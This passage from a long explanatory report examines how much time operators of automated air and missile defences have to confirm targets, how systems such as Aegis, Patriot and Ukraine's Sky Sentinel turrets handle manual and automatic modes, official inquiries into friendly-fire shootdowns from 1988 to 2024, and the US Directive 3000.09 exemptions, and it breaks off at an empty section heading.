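If several missiles arrive together, the crew also need time to deal with each one. Suppose that eight missiles arrive within 30 seconds and each confirmation takes 10 seconds. An operator who has only those 30 seconds can confirm three, and the other five go unconfirmed. In general:

number confirmed = operators × seconds available ÷ seconds per confirmation

Three operators could cover all eight missiles if they divided the tracks without overlap, and early detection would also help. Suppose all eight are the slower missiles from the table and appear over the horizon within 30 seconds of each other. An operator has 55 seconds to confirm each one, so the last deadline falls 85 seconds after the first track is ready. One operator needs 80 seconds for eight confirmations and could just manage if they had no other duties and did not hesitate. More operators would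 not help against the faster missiles, which leave only 5 seconds for a confirmation that takes 10.

Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Aegis school, told Scharre that manual control works well against one or two missiles. But a watch of ten or twelve people may also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off patrol boats while cruise missiles come in from several directions. "You want the man in the loop as much as possible," Galluch said, but a crew can be overwhelmed.

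An officer could instead approve a whole group, such as every fast object on one bearing. This takes one decision, but the approval also covers any friendly aircraft that the software has wrongly put in the group.

An automated gun can also be overwhelmed, because its ammunition is limited. According to General Dynamics (2024), the Phalanx gun holds 1,550 rounds and fires 3,000 or 4,500 a minute, enough for 31 or 21 seconds of firing. If each missile took a three-second burst, the gun would run out during the seventh burst at the higher rate, and removing the human decision would not protect the ship from an eighth missile.

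### Mortar rounds, tank rockets and drones

The same subtraction gives very different results for other weapons. The drone rows assume that the gun has a range of 1 kilometre and that tracking and identification take 10 seconds.

| Weapon | First detected | Time from launch or detection to impact | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket or mortar round fired from 4 km | 5 s after launch | 29 s from launch | 11 s |
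| Rocket-propelled grenade at 300 m/s | At launch, 100 m away | 0.3 s | None |
| Guided anti-tank missile at 200 m/s | At launch, 2 km away | 10 s | At most 8 s |
| Propeller drone at 55 m/s | 10 km away | 3 min | 2.5 min |
| Propeller drone at 55 m/s | 2 km away | 36 s | 8 s |
| Jet drone at 220 m/s | 10 km away | 45 s | 31 s |
| Jet drone at 220 m/s | 2 km away | 9 s | None |

If one ignores air resistance, a mortar round fired at 45 degrees stays in the air for about √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is 9.8. For 4 kilometres, that is 29 seconds. The radar needs perhaps 5 seconds to detect the round and 5 more to calculate where it will land. A defending gun with a reach of 1.5 kilometres must open fire about 8 seconds before impact. That leaves 11 seconds, enough for one confirmation, but a mortar team can have several rounds in the air by then. The operator would also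 have little to add about the round itself, and would do better to check whether a friendly helicopter is in the line of fire.

A person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to a flash of light, so nobody can approve a shot at a grenade fired from 100 metres away. A guided missile fired from 2 kilometres might leave time to press a button, but the crew would first have to notice the alarm and understand it.

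Slow drones usually leave plenty of time for confirmation. The Shahed attack drones that Russia fires at Ukraine fly at less than 200 kilometres per hour, or about 55 metres per second, according to Kyiv Post. Meduza's *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that the newer jet-powered models are three to four times as fast.

Operators can still run out of time to confirm targets when many drones arrive at once. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones* reports that Russia launched 63,000 attack drones in the first nine months of 2026, or about 230 a day. A few operators could handle that many if the drones were spread evenly over the country and an eight-hour night, with one arriving every two minutes, but Russia can send dozens or hundreds in one night and direct many of them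 at one city.

Cost also pushes the decision to fire closer to impact. CBS News reported in 2024 that the US Navy had sometimes used missiles costing up to $4 million against drones that might cost $10,000. A defender that saves its missiles for bigger threats must use short-range guns against the drones. The gun's crew can identify a drone as it approaches, but only if a sensor has found it well before it comes within range.

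### Automatic modes on warships

Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a person normally controls the Phalanx gun directly and switches it to automatic when there are more threats than a human can track and engage. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and displays "recommend fire", and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer selects the target, fires and assesses whether the target has been destroyed, though the operator can break off using a manual override. The computer uses preset criteria based on motion, such as whether an object is closing on the ship and whether its speed is within set limits, so a friendly aircraft on the wrong path could also meet them.

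The current version, Block 1B, has a thermal camera. *Last line of defense*, a page from the manufacturer, RTX, describes control stations where operators can identify a target by eye before firing. This helps most against the slower targets the U.S. Navy lists for this version, including small boats, helicopters and drones. A supersonic missile would be within the gun's range for less than two seconds.

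In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile in the Red Sea. RedState (2024), a partisan American outlet, reported that the missile came within a mile before the ship's Phalanx gun engaged it. At 300 metres per second, a missile a mile away would hit in about five seconds. The official statement RedState quotes confirms the shootdown but does not give the distance or the weapon.

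Aegis gives a crew more choice. Scharre describes four settings:

- Manual: sailors carry out each step of the engagement themselves.
- Semi-Auto: the computer prepares part of the firing solution, and a person decides whether to fire.
- Auto SM: the computer does more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile leaves.
- Auto-Special: the computer fires at anything that meets the preset conditions unless a person stops it.

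The crew can apply different settings to different threats at the same time, such as Auto SM to aircraft and Auto-Special to cruise missiles. The Navy calls these instructions doctrine statements. The crew writes them months before a deployment, using intelligence about the region, and the captain approves them. Only the captain may activate them, though the captain can delegate this in writing to the tactical action officer, who runs the fight on the captain's behalf. The statements for a saturation attack can be grouped under a single button. Galluch was comfortable sailing for months with none of them active, as long as they were tested and ready.

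There is also a physical safeguard, the Fire Inhibit Switch. No current can reach the weapons unless someone inserts a key into the switch and turns it, regardless of the computer's commands. In the demonstration, the officer turned the key just before each shot and turned it back right after, even in Auto-Special. With a single target on the screen, turning the key comes close to approving the shot. In a saturation attack, the key would have to stay on, so one turn would permit every launch until someone turned it back.

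An operator who can only stop a shot is under the same time pressure as one who must approve it. An operator who cannot confirm a target in 5 seconds is unlikely to notice a wrong target and cancel the shot in that time. Aegis adds a little time because the crew can destroy their own missile in flight, as Galluch's team did in a simulated shot. An interceptor flying at 1,000 metres per second takes 15 seconds to reach a target 15 kilometres away, so the crew has at most that long to destroy it. Phalanx is a gun, and its shells cannot be recalled, so an override mainly prevents the next burst.

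American warships without Aegis may carry the Ship Self-Defense System, which links their radars, guns, missiles and decoys. *Close-In Weapon System Radar* describes a mode that only recommends an engagement and an automatic mode that can fire weapons, jam an incoming missile's radar or launch decoys. By the earlier threshold calculation, a crew can let the computer release decoys on much weaker evidence than it needs to fire, because mistakenly using a decoy against an airliner only wastes the decoy, while firing a missile may kill everyone on board.

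### Patriot, Iron Dome and Trophy

In 2003, Patriot crews had far less control over the criteria than Aegis crews do. Scharre describes a system with a handful of modes, governed by rules its designers had written years before. The crew chose the mode at their consoles, and in automatic mode the battery fired at what it classed as a threat unless they intervened. They could not rewrite the classification rules for local conditions and might not fully understand them.

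Patriot operators were also less experienced. Galluch had served for 18 years before taking command of an Aegis ship, whereas a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision to fire in the first of Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003. Scharre concludes that Aegis reflects the intentions of the captain, and Patriot those of its designers. The contrast is useful, but it compares Patriot at its worst with Aegis as the head of the Aegis school presented it years later. It does not show how Patriot crews work now.

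Israel's Iron Dome protects towns and bases against rockets. Its radar tracks each rocket, and its computer predicts the point of impact. If the rocket will land in open country, the battery can let it fall. Commanders decide in advance which areas to defend, so the decision to intercept depends mainly on where the rocket will land. Soldiers in the control centre supervise the battery and can withhold an interception. Public accounts differ on whether they normally approve each interception or only watch for mistakes.

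Trophy, another Israeli system, protects tanks and other armoured vehicles. Radars on the vehicle detect an incoming projectile, a computer works out whether it will hit, and a launcher fires a burst of metal at it close to the hull. The crew switch the system on before they enter danger and can switch it off when friendly soldiers are near enough to be hurt. Once it is on, they have no time to stop it from firing at an individual grenade, so they have to exercise their judgement when deciding whether to switch it on.

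### The counter-drone guns of 2025 and 2026

Ukraine's Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun on a turret that aims itself. Radar points its camera at an object, and software tracks the object, allows for wind and calculates how far ahead to aim. The system must also distinguish drones from birds. In early October 2026 Ukraine had at least 12 such turrets in Kyiv, and they had already shot down jet-powered drones. In *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (Ayobami, 2026), the air force's spokesman, Yuri Ignat, says the turrets reach "about one kilometre plus" and need a suitable angle of approach. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) also lists bad weather as a weakness.

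A jet drone at 220 metres per second crosses the last kilometre in under five seconds. This explains why aiming needs to be automatic, but not who decides to fire. The developers told Ukrainian media in 2025 that the turret detects, tracks and fires "all autonomously". UNITED24 Media later wrote that an operator "simply monitors the system" while the turret aims, which suggests a human on the loop. *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones* (Farrell, 2026) mentions only that AI is used "to aim". None of these accounts specifies who activates the turret, what limits that person sets or how the operator stops it.

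The turrets' location puts some limits on what they might engage. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, an air force reserve officer, explained in NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that the turrets stand close to critical infrastructure and engage drones on their final approach. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so an airliner should not appear in front of the camera, but a friendly drone might. Ukraine's own interceptor drones brought down most of the Shaheds until recently, and a turret must be able to tell these interceptors from Russian drones.

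The American Bullfrog gun has a similar task. TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026) reports that it finds, identifies and tracks a drone by itself, then presents it to an operator, who must approve the shot. But Sengupta's *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE* calls the gun "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop", which would mean that it can fire without approval. The two accounts may describe different settings, or one may use the terms loosely.

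The US Marines' version of the Bullfrog counter-drone weapon reaches 800 metres, and a drone at 55 metres per second covers that distance in about 15 seconds. An operator could approve a shot at one drone in that time. The manufacturer claims in C-UAS Hub that Bullfrog neutralised seven drones in one Army trial scenario, though it does not say how far apart they were. If all seven arrived together, the operator would have about two seconds for each. An operator approving every shot at that pace would probably be reacting to the software's label.

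### Choices made before the attack

When there is no time to confirm each target, people must decide in advance what the system may fire at. A captain might allow it to engage only objects within 20 kilometres, below 50 metres, faster than 250 metres per second and on course to pass within 500 metres of the ship. The height limit would exclude cruising airliners, which may be fast enough but fly at about 10,000 metres. The minimum speed would exclude airliners coming in to land, which fly at only about 70 metres per second, and helicopters. A friendly fighter returning low and fast to a nearby carrier could meet all four conditions. The captain would therefore also have to exclude aircraft that return the right IFF code, and set a safe corridor for friendly aircraft whose IFF equipment has failed.

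Criteria based on motion separate objects best when the threat is fast. A propeller drone flies at about the speed of a light aircraft, so the two cannot be told apart by speed, but a slow drone often leaves time for a person to look. The hardest cases are slow drones that arrive in large numbers or are detected only when they are close, because their motion does not identify them and a person does not have time to check each one.

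Strict limits also use up time, because a captain who wants to be surer that an object is heading for the ship must let it come closer. If the radar's estimate of the object's course is wrong by one degree, the predicted passing point is off by 350 metres at a range of 20 kilometres but by less than 90 metres at 5 kilometres.

Crews can test their criteria on ordinary traffic. When an Aegis ship arrives in a region, the crew activate the doctrine statements with the firing key off and see whether anything nearby would trigger a shot. A clean result is some reassurance, but if 300 aircraft pass without triggering the system, the true rate of false triggers could still be as high as about 1%. The test also uses peacetime traffic, so it doesn't show how the criteria would treat damaged aircraft coming home during a battle.

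How long the automatic mode is on matters as much as the criteria. Suppose that 1,000 harmless aircraft pass a ship in a month and one in a thousand meets every criterion by accident. If the mode is always on, the crew should expect one false engagement a month. If it is on for only half an hour that month, the expected number falls to about 1/1,440, assuming that traffic is steady. But a real attack could bring more friendly aircraft close to the ship during that half hour.

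Warnings can keep harmless aircraft out of the zone, but only if pilots have time to respond. An airliner at 250 metres per second covers 30 kilometres in two minutes. If its pilot needs that long to hear a radio call, realise whom it is for and turn away, the ship must call while the airliner is at least 30 kilometres from the edge of the automatic zone. Published airspace closures give pilots more notice. People on the ground need warnings too. In Kyiv, officials told residents to stay away from windows while the turrets fire, because wreckage and fragments can reach homes.

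Someone must also decide in advance who may release weapons. *Battle Orders*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of US Navy training material, tells captains to state in their battle orders how much freedom the tactical action officer has. It also recommends engagement criteria and pre-planned responses for a sudden move from peace to combat. A captain can write these orders before any missile is in the air, with time to question each assumption and ask others to look for mistakes.

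That advantage disappears if the preparation is rushed. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial of requests to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". The memo puts pressure on officials at the earlier approval stage, when they still have time to ask what else will be flying near the gun, though it does not govern individual shots.

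## Mistaken engagements by air defences

A captain who sets careful limits before an attack still depends on the system and the crew to apply them to the right object. Official inquiries examined five cases between 1988 and 2024 in which air defences shot down the wrong aircraft. Two were airliners and three were friendly military aircraft, and 469 people died in total. In at least four of the five cases, a person decided to fire.

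### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, an early Aegis ship, was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The cruiser's crew mistook the Airbus for an Iranian F-14 fighter, and Captain Will Rogers authorised the missiles that killed all 290 people on board.

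The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared reports from the ship's crew with recordings from its computers. The airliner had been at 10,000 feet and climbing, inside its air corridor, at 400 to 475 miles per hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had at first told the public that it was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside the corridor. The radar had measured the flight correctly, but people misread or misreported the measurements.

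People in the command centre also reported a military IFF code that they associated with Iranian F-14s, but the airliner sent a civil code throughout its flight, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The recordings show no such military code from the airliner. A likely explanation is that an operator left the IFF equipment set to listen at the airport after the airliner had flown on, and picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The crew would then have attributed that aircraft's genuine reply to the airliner.

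The crew of USS Vincennes tried to check whether the contact was a scheduled flight. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor looked through the published timetable and reported that no flight was due. The room was dark, the flight was late, and the sailor had to allow for a time difference. The flight took off at 9:47 in the time zone the American investigators used, which was 10:17 at the airport.

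All this happened within a few minutes, during a gun battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* describes 3 minutes and 45 seconds in which one team in the command centre worked frantically against the gunboats. A forward gun jammed, and when Rogers turned the ship hard to bring the aft gun to bear, loose objects flew across the room.

Crowe later said that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports. On that account, Rogers wanted proof that the aircraft was harmless. If he had presumed it was civilian, he would have needed evidence that it was hostile before firing, and the only such evidence came from the crew's mistaken reports.

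Fogarty's team attributed much of the error to stress and to what it called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously fit new information to that expectation. The investigators faulted one officer, Commander Lustig, for not adequately checking the information he passed to the captain. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci approved the findings but told Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

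A second American ship, the frigate USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft. Its crew judged it non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle, so the two crews can't be compared fairly, but its crew's assessment shows that the available sensor data could support the correct judgement.

### Patriot and the British Tornado

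On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British board of inquiry's findings. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, received no reply, and launched, which complied with their self-defence rules of engagement.

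The false classification came from overly broad criteria. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met the criteria as the pilot began to descend towards the air base. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

Two separate IFF problems left the jet without a friendly identity:

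- The Tornado did not answer in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode. The board concluded that its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that gave the crew no cockpit warning.
- The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft carried, because nobody had loaded the codes.

A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. The Mode 1 codes might also have saved the aircraft, but only if the fault had left that mode working.

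The crew's IFF check was also less independent than it looked, because the absence of a reply was already one of the characteristics the computer used to recognise a missile. A crew who saw the missile symbol and then received no reply could easily think they had two pieces of evidence, when the second partly repeated the first.

The board listed "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF set.

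The army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. If the crew that engaged the Tornado had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But a crew facing a real anti-radiation missile could have lost their radar, and perhaps their lives, by waiting. Tighter criteria would have reduced the danger to friendly aircraft without requiring the crew to take that risk.

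The Tornado's crew had followed the published speeds and heights for their return. The planners who wrote those procedures had not properly accounted for the positions of the Patriot batteries. Another procedure covered aircraft whose IFF had failed, but pilots could use it only if they knew about the failure. After the inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

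### Patriot and the US Navy F/A-18

Eleven days later, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. This time the system had classified the jet as an attacking ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon. The full report is classified, but the board warns in its public summary that there is often too little data to determine the exact causes of such incidents.

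According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the battery's display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, possibly because of interference between Patriot radars. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending only to prepare for a shot, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. If this account is right, a human order triggered the launch although nobody had decided to fire.

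The Defense Science Board blamed three wider shortcomings for the Patriot incidents. The encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks, although commanders tended to assume they did, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating method was also largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust software designed for heavy missile attacks.

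In 30 days of the war in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose the software recognised all nine missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile. It would then have raised about nine false alarms, so an operator should have treated each "missile" label as only about 50% likely to be correct.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it. This would be hardest in the heavy attacks for which the army wanted automation. The board expected future batteries to face missiles and aircraft at the same time, which would make identification even harder.

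In the third incident the board examined, from the same war, an American aircrew made the opposite mistake and fired on a Patriot battery that it took for an enemy missile site.

### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an air-defence unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired two missiles, about half a minute apart, at a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran's main airport. All 176 people on board died. Iran had attacked American bases in Iraq with ballistic missiles a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace to civil flights.

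According to the final report of Iran's civil aviation investigators, published in March 2021, the crew of a mobile launcher failed to realign its radar with north after moving it, leaving an error of more than 100 degrees. The radar detected an airliner climbing away from the airport, but the error made the aircraft seem to be coming from a different direction. The operator tried to report the contact to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. Procedure required the operator not to fire without approval, but the operator decided that the contact was a threat and fired.

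General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. The ten-second figure may be unreliable because it comes from the force that fired, and Iran had denied shooting down the aircraft for three days. Ukraine and Canada rejected Iran's final report as inadequate. A Canadian forensic team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. It concluded that the operator had probably misidentified the airliner, but held senior Iranian officials responsible for the conditions that made this possible, including the open airspace.

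The launcher had a human operator, who was required to get a second person's approval before firing. That rule might have saved the airliner if the operator had followed it, because staff at the centre could have asked the airport what had just taken off. But an order to wait for approval is a weak safeguard when the radio link may fail and the operator believes a missile is seconds away.

### USS Gettysburg

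The most thoroughly documented recent case occurred in the Red Sea late on 21 December 2024 (GMT), when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. Both crew members of the first jet ejected before the missile struck and survived. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The Gettysburg also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

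The cruiser Gettysburg was directing the strike group's air defence. Houthi forces had fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the group that night in response to American air strikes, sooner than the crew expected. The crew mistook the first jet for another of those missiles.

The ship lost track of the jets' identity because several systems were limited or faulty at once. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar. Link 16, the data link on which friendly aircraft report their positions, had failed repeatedly and was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system was also faulty.

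The people on duty did not know about the IFF fault. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch had changed while the jets were returning, and that the new operators saw them as unknown contacts despite "multiple data points" that marked them as friendly. Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Because the people on duty thought the IFF equipment worked, they had reason to be suspicious of a jet that did not reply, but a missing reply would have meant little if they had known about the fault.

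Captain Justin Hodges, the ship's commanding officer, decided to fire. Investigators found that he had "low situational awareness" and that the team in the combat information centre could not help him regain it. The decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). The investigators also blamed people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology.

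Warnings reached the strike group's staff. At 11:25 p.m. its lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track the crew had identified as an anti-ship missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the carrier's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. According to TWZ, people ignored or did not hear other calls to stop. A human veto is of little use if the people who know the target is friendly cannot reach those controlling the weapon.

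The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), stresses a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up firmly when something seems wrong) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion in the group. The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident. It had taken no part in planning that night's air strikes. When commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, Hodges was surprised enough to call his superiors.

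A Navy surface officer told TWZ that the problem connecting IFF with Aegis existed across the fleet. A second official, a senior Navy officer, said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* had called the shootdown puzzling because the Gettysburg had far better sensors and data fusion than the Vincennes had in 1988. However, better fusion software could not compensate for friendly reports that arrived late or not at all.

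Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, gave an earlier account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. In Eyer's version, the ship was under orders to shoot at anything not positively identified as friendly. One operator received a valid IFF reply from the jet before the crew reduced the radar coverage, but when the radar found the jet again, someone labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report this, but the message stuck in the computer. The official findings support Eyer's general account of radar and IFF trouble, but these details depend on his unnamed sources.

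The Navy judged the two cruiser captains very differently. After the Vincennes incident, the Pentagon excused the captain, who had acted on false reports from the crew. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges's decision on the "totality of information available" and held Hodges partly responsible for the ship's condition and the crew's skill. The Gettysburg approach gives commanders a stronger reason to check before a battle whether their IFF works.

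### Losses in the war with Iran

*Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports that at least four American fighters have been lost to apparent friendly fire in the 2026 war with Iran. Neither of the two incidents has a published final inquiry.

Three of the aircraft were F-15Es, which Kuwaiti forces shot down over Kuwait on 2 March. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. That phrase could suggest a ground-based battery, but sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both aircraft types carry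 IFF equipment, and that nobody has explained why the Kuwaiti pilot did not identify the F-15Es before firing.

New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses these losses alongside the Patriot and Gettysburg cases. If a fighter pilot fired the missiles, however, the incident is more like the 1994 case in which American F-15 pilots mistook two Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, and is poor evidence about automated defences.

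The fourth aircraft, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Its pilot ejected and was rescued. In a preliminary assessment, US Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft after Iranian drone and missile attacks (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Central Command has not said what the other crew saw, how they identified the F-16 or how long they had to decide.

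### How the five cases compare

The last two columns of the table are judgements, made with hindsight, of whether a delay or a separate source of evidence would probably have prevented the shot if the crew had been able to wait or to reach that source.

| Case | Mode | Did a person approve the shot? | More time | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Manual decision, based on the crew's reports | Yes, the captain | Probably, if someone had reread the height and IFF data | Probably; the Sides had judged the aircraft non-hostile |
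| Tornado, 2003 | Computer classified the target and the crew launched | Yes, the battery crew | Probably; the classification would have changed | Probably; a fuller air picture would have helped |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, by Scharre's account | Apparently not; an officer only ordered the launchers ready | Unclear | Probably, if another radar had shown no missile |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Manual launch | The operator did, without the required outside approval | Probably, if the operator had used it to reach the centre | Probably; the airport knew which flight had left |
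| Gettysburg, 2024 | Manual decision, based on a false identification | Yes, the captain | Uncertain; warnings went unheeded for minutes | Probably; others in the group had evidence that the jets were friendly |

In at least four of these shootdowns, a person approved the shot. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved the computer's classification, which they had been trained to trust. The Vincennes crew made the opposite error, believing one another's reports over the correct data on their screens. A rule that only requires someone to approve the shot would have changed neither outcome.

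An independent check looks more promising than extra time. In most of the cases, someone outside the firing crew had the information that would have stopped the shot, or could have obtained it quickly. But such a check depends on working communications, which had failed or were badly degraded in three of the five cases. It also depends on what the people outside the crew know. If the headquarters in the Tornado case had seen only an aircraft without an IFF reply, it might have agreed with the battery.

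None of the five mistaken engagements happened during a saturation attack. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and Rogers had nearly four, and the mistaken targets were all crewed aircraft. The cases are therefore most relevant to defences that face a mixture of aircraft and missiles, and have very little relevance to a gun that fires at mortar rounds over its own base. They also don't show how much risk caution adds, because nobody holds this kind of inquiry when a battery waits, checks and loses nothing.

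### Why the cases give no error rate

Calculating how often air defences make such mistakes requires the total number of engagements, including the correct ones. Armed forces rarely publish that total. The Gettysburg investigation report has 152 pages on a single night, while a correct interception may get one line in a press release.

Patriot's record in 2003 comes closest to a usable total of engagements. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. Adding the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down gives eleven known targets, of which 18% were friendly. The risk to a friendly flight was much lower, at two losses in 41,000 sorties, or one in 20,500.

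Neither figure is a reliable forecast. With only two events, the underlying risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 170,000 flights to one in 5,700, even if such accidents occurred independently. The list of briefings in the board's report also mentions Patriot volley numbers as high as 15, so eleven could be an undercount, although several volleys may have been aimed at one target. The army has also had more than two decades to change the software and training.

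The Navy's investigation reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack its forces in the Red Sea between October 2023 and the Gettysburg incident. Dividing the one lost jet by 200 would not give a meaningful error rate, because an attempt may involve several weapons, some of which never needed intercepting, and the figure leaves out the friendly aircraft that the ships tracked and correctly did not fire on.

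The count of mistakes is incomplete as well. The public knows about the Gettysburg's second missile, which missed, and about the third jet, which it did not fire at, because investigators were looking into the loss of the first jet. If a ship fires at a false track over empty sea, there may be no wreckage and no reason for an outside inquiry. Leaving successes out of the public record makes air defences look more dangerous than they are, while leaving out false shots makes them look safer. Nobody outside the armed forces can tell which effect is larger.

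The same gap prevents a comparison between human and automatic firing, because which has the lower error rate depends on how many engagements each decided. Suppose that the five mistakes came from 1,000 engagements, and that people decided four of the five. If people had approved 950 of the 1,000 engagements, their error rate would be 4 in 950, or 0.4%, against 1 in 50, or 2%, for automatic fire. If they had approved only 500, the rates would be 0.8% for people and 0.2% for automatic fire.

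## What the rules allow without human confirmation

Governments have had to write rules for automatic fire without knowing how often it goes wrong. The United States has published the most detailed rules. Since 2012 the US Defense Department has exempted some defensive weapons that choose their own targets from its most senior review, and in 2023 it extended the exemption to more uses.

### The 2012 exemption for local defence

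Directive 3000.09 has never banned autonomous weapons. Under the first edition, issued in November 2012, three senior officials had to approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless its intended use fell into one of three exempt groups. Paragraph 4.c(2) of the Department of Defense's 2012 text describes the group that covers point defence. A weapon had to meet five conditions to belong to it:

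- A human supervised it.
- It did not select people as targets.
- Its task was local defence.
- It intercepted "time-critical or saturation attacks".
- It provided static defence of a crewed installation, or onboard defence of a crewed platform such as a ship or tank.

Phalanx and C-RAM fit this description closely. The fourth condition required an attack to be either time-critical or a saturation attack, so a single supersonic missile met it, and so did a large group of slow drones.

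A weapon that failed any of the conditions, including the one about people, needed approval from the three officials. A supervised gun that selected people approaching a fence as targets would not have been exempt, but the department could still have fielded it if the officials approved.

One of the other two groups covered semi-autonomous weapons, and the other covered autonomous weapons, such as jammers, that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The department also required that, if an uncrewed vehicle carrying a semi-autonomous weapon lost its radio link, the weapon must not attack targets that no authorised operator had selected.

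### What the 2023 revision added

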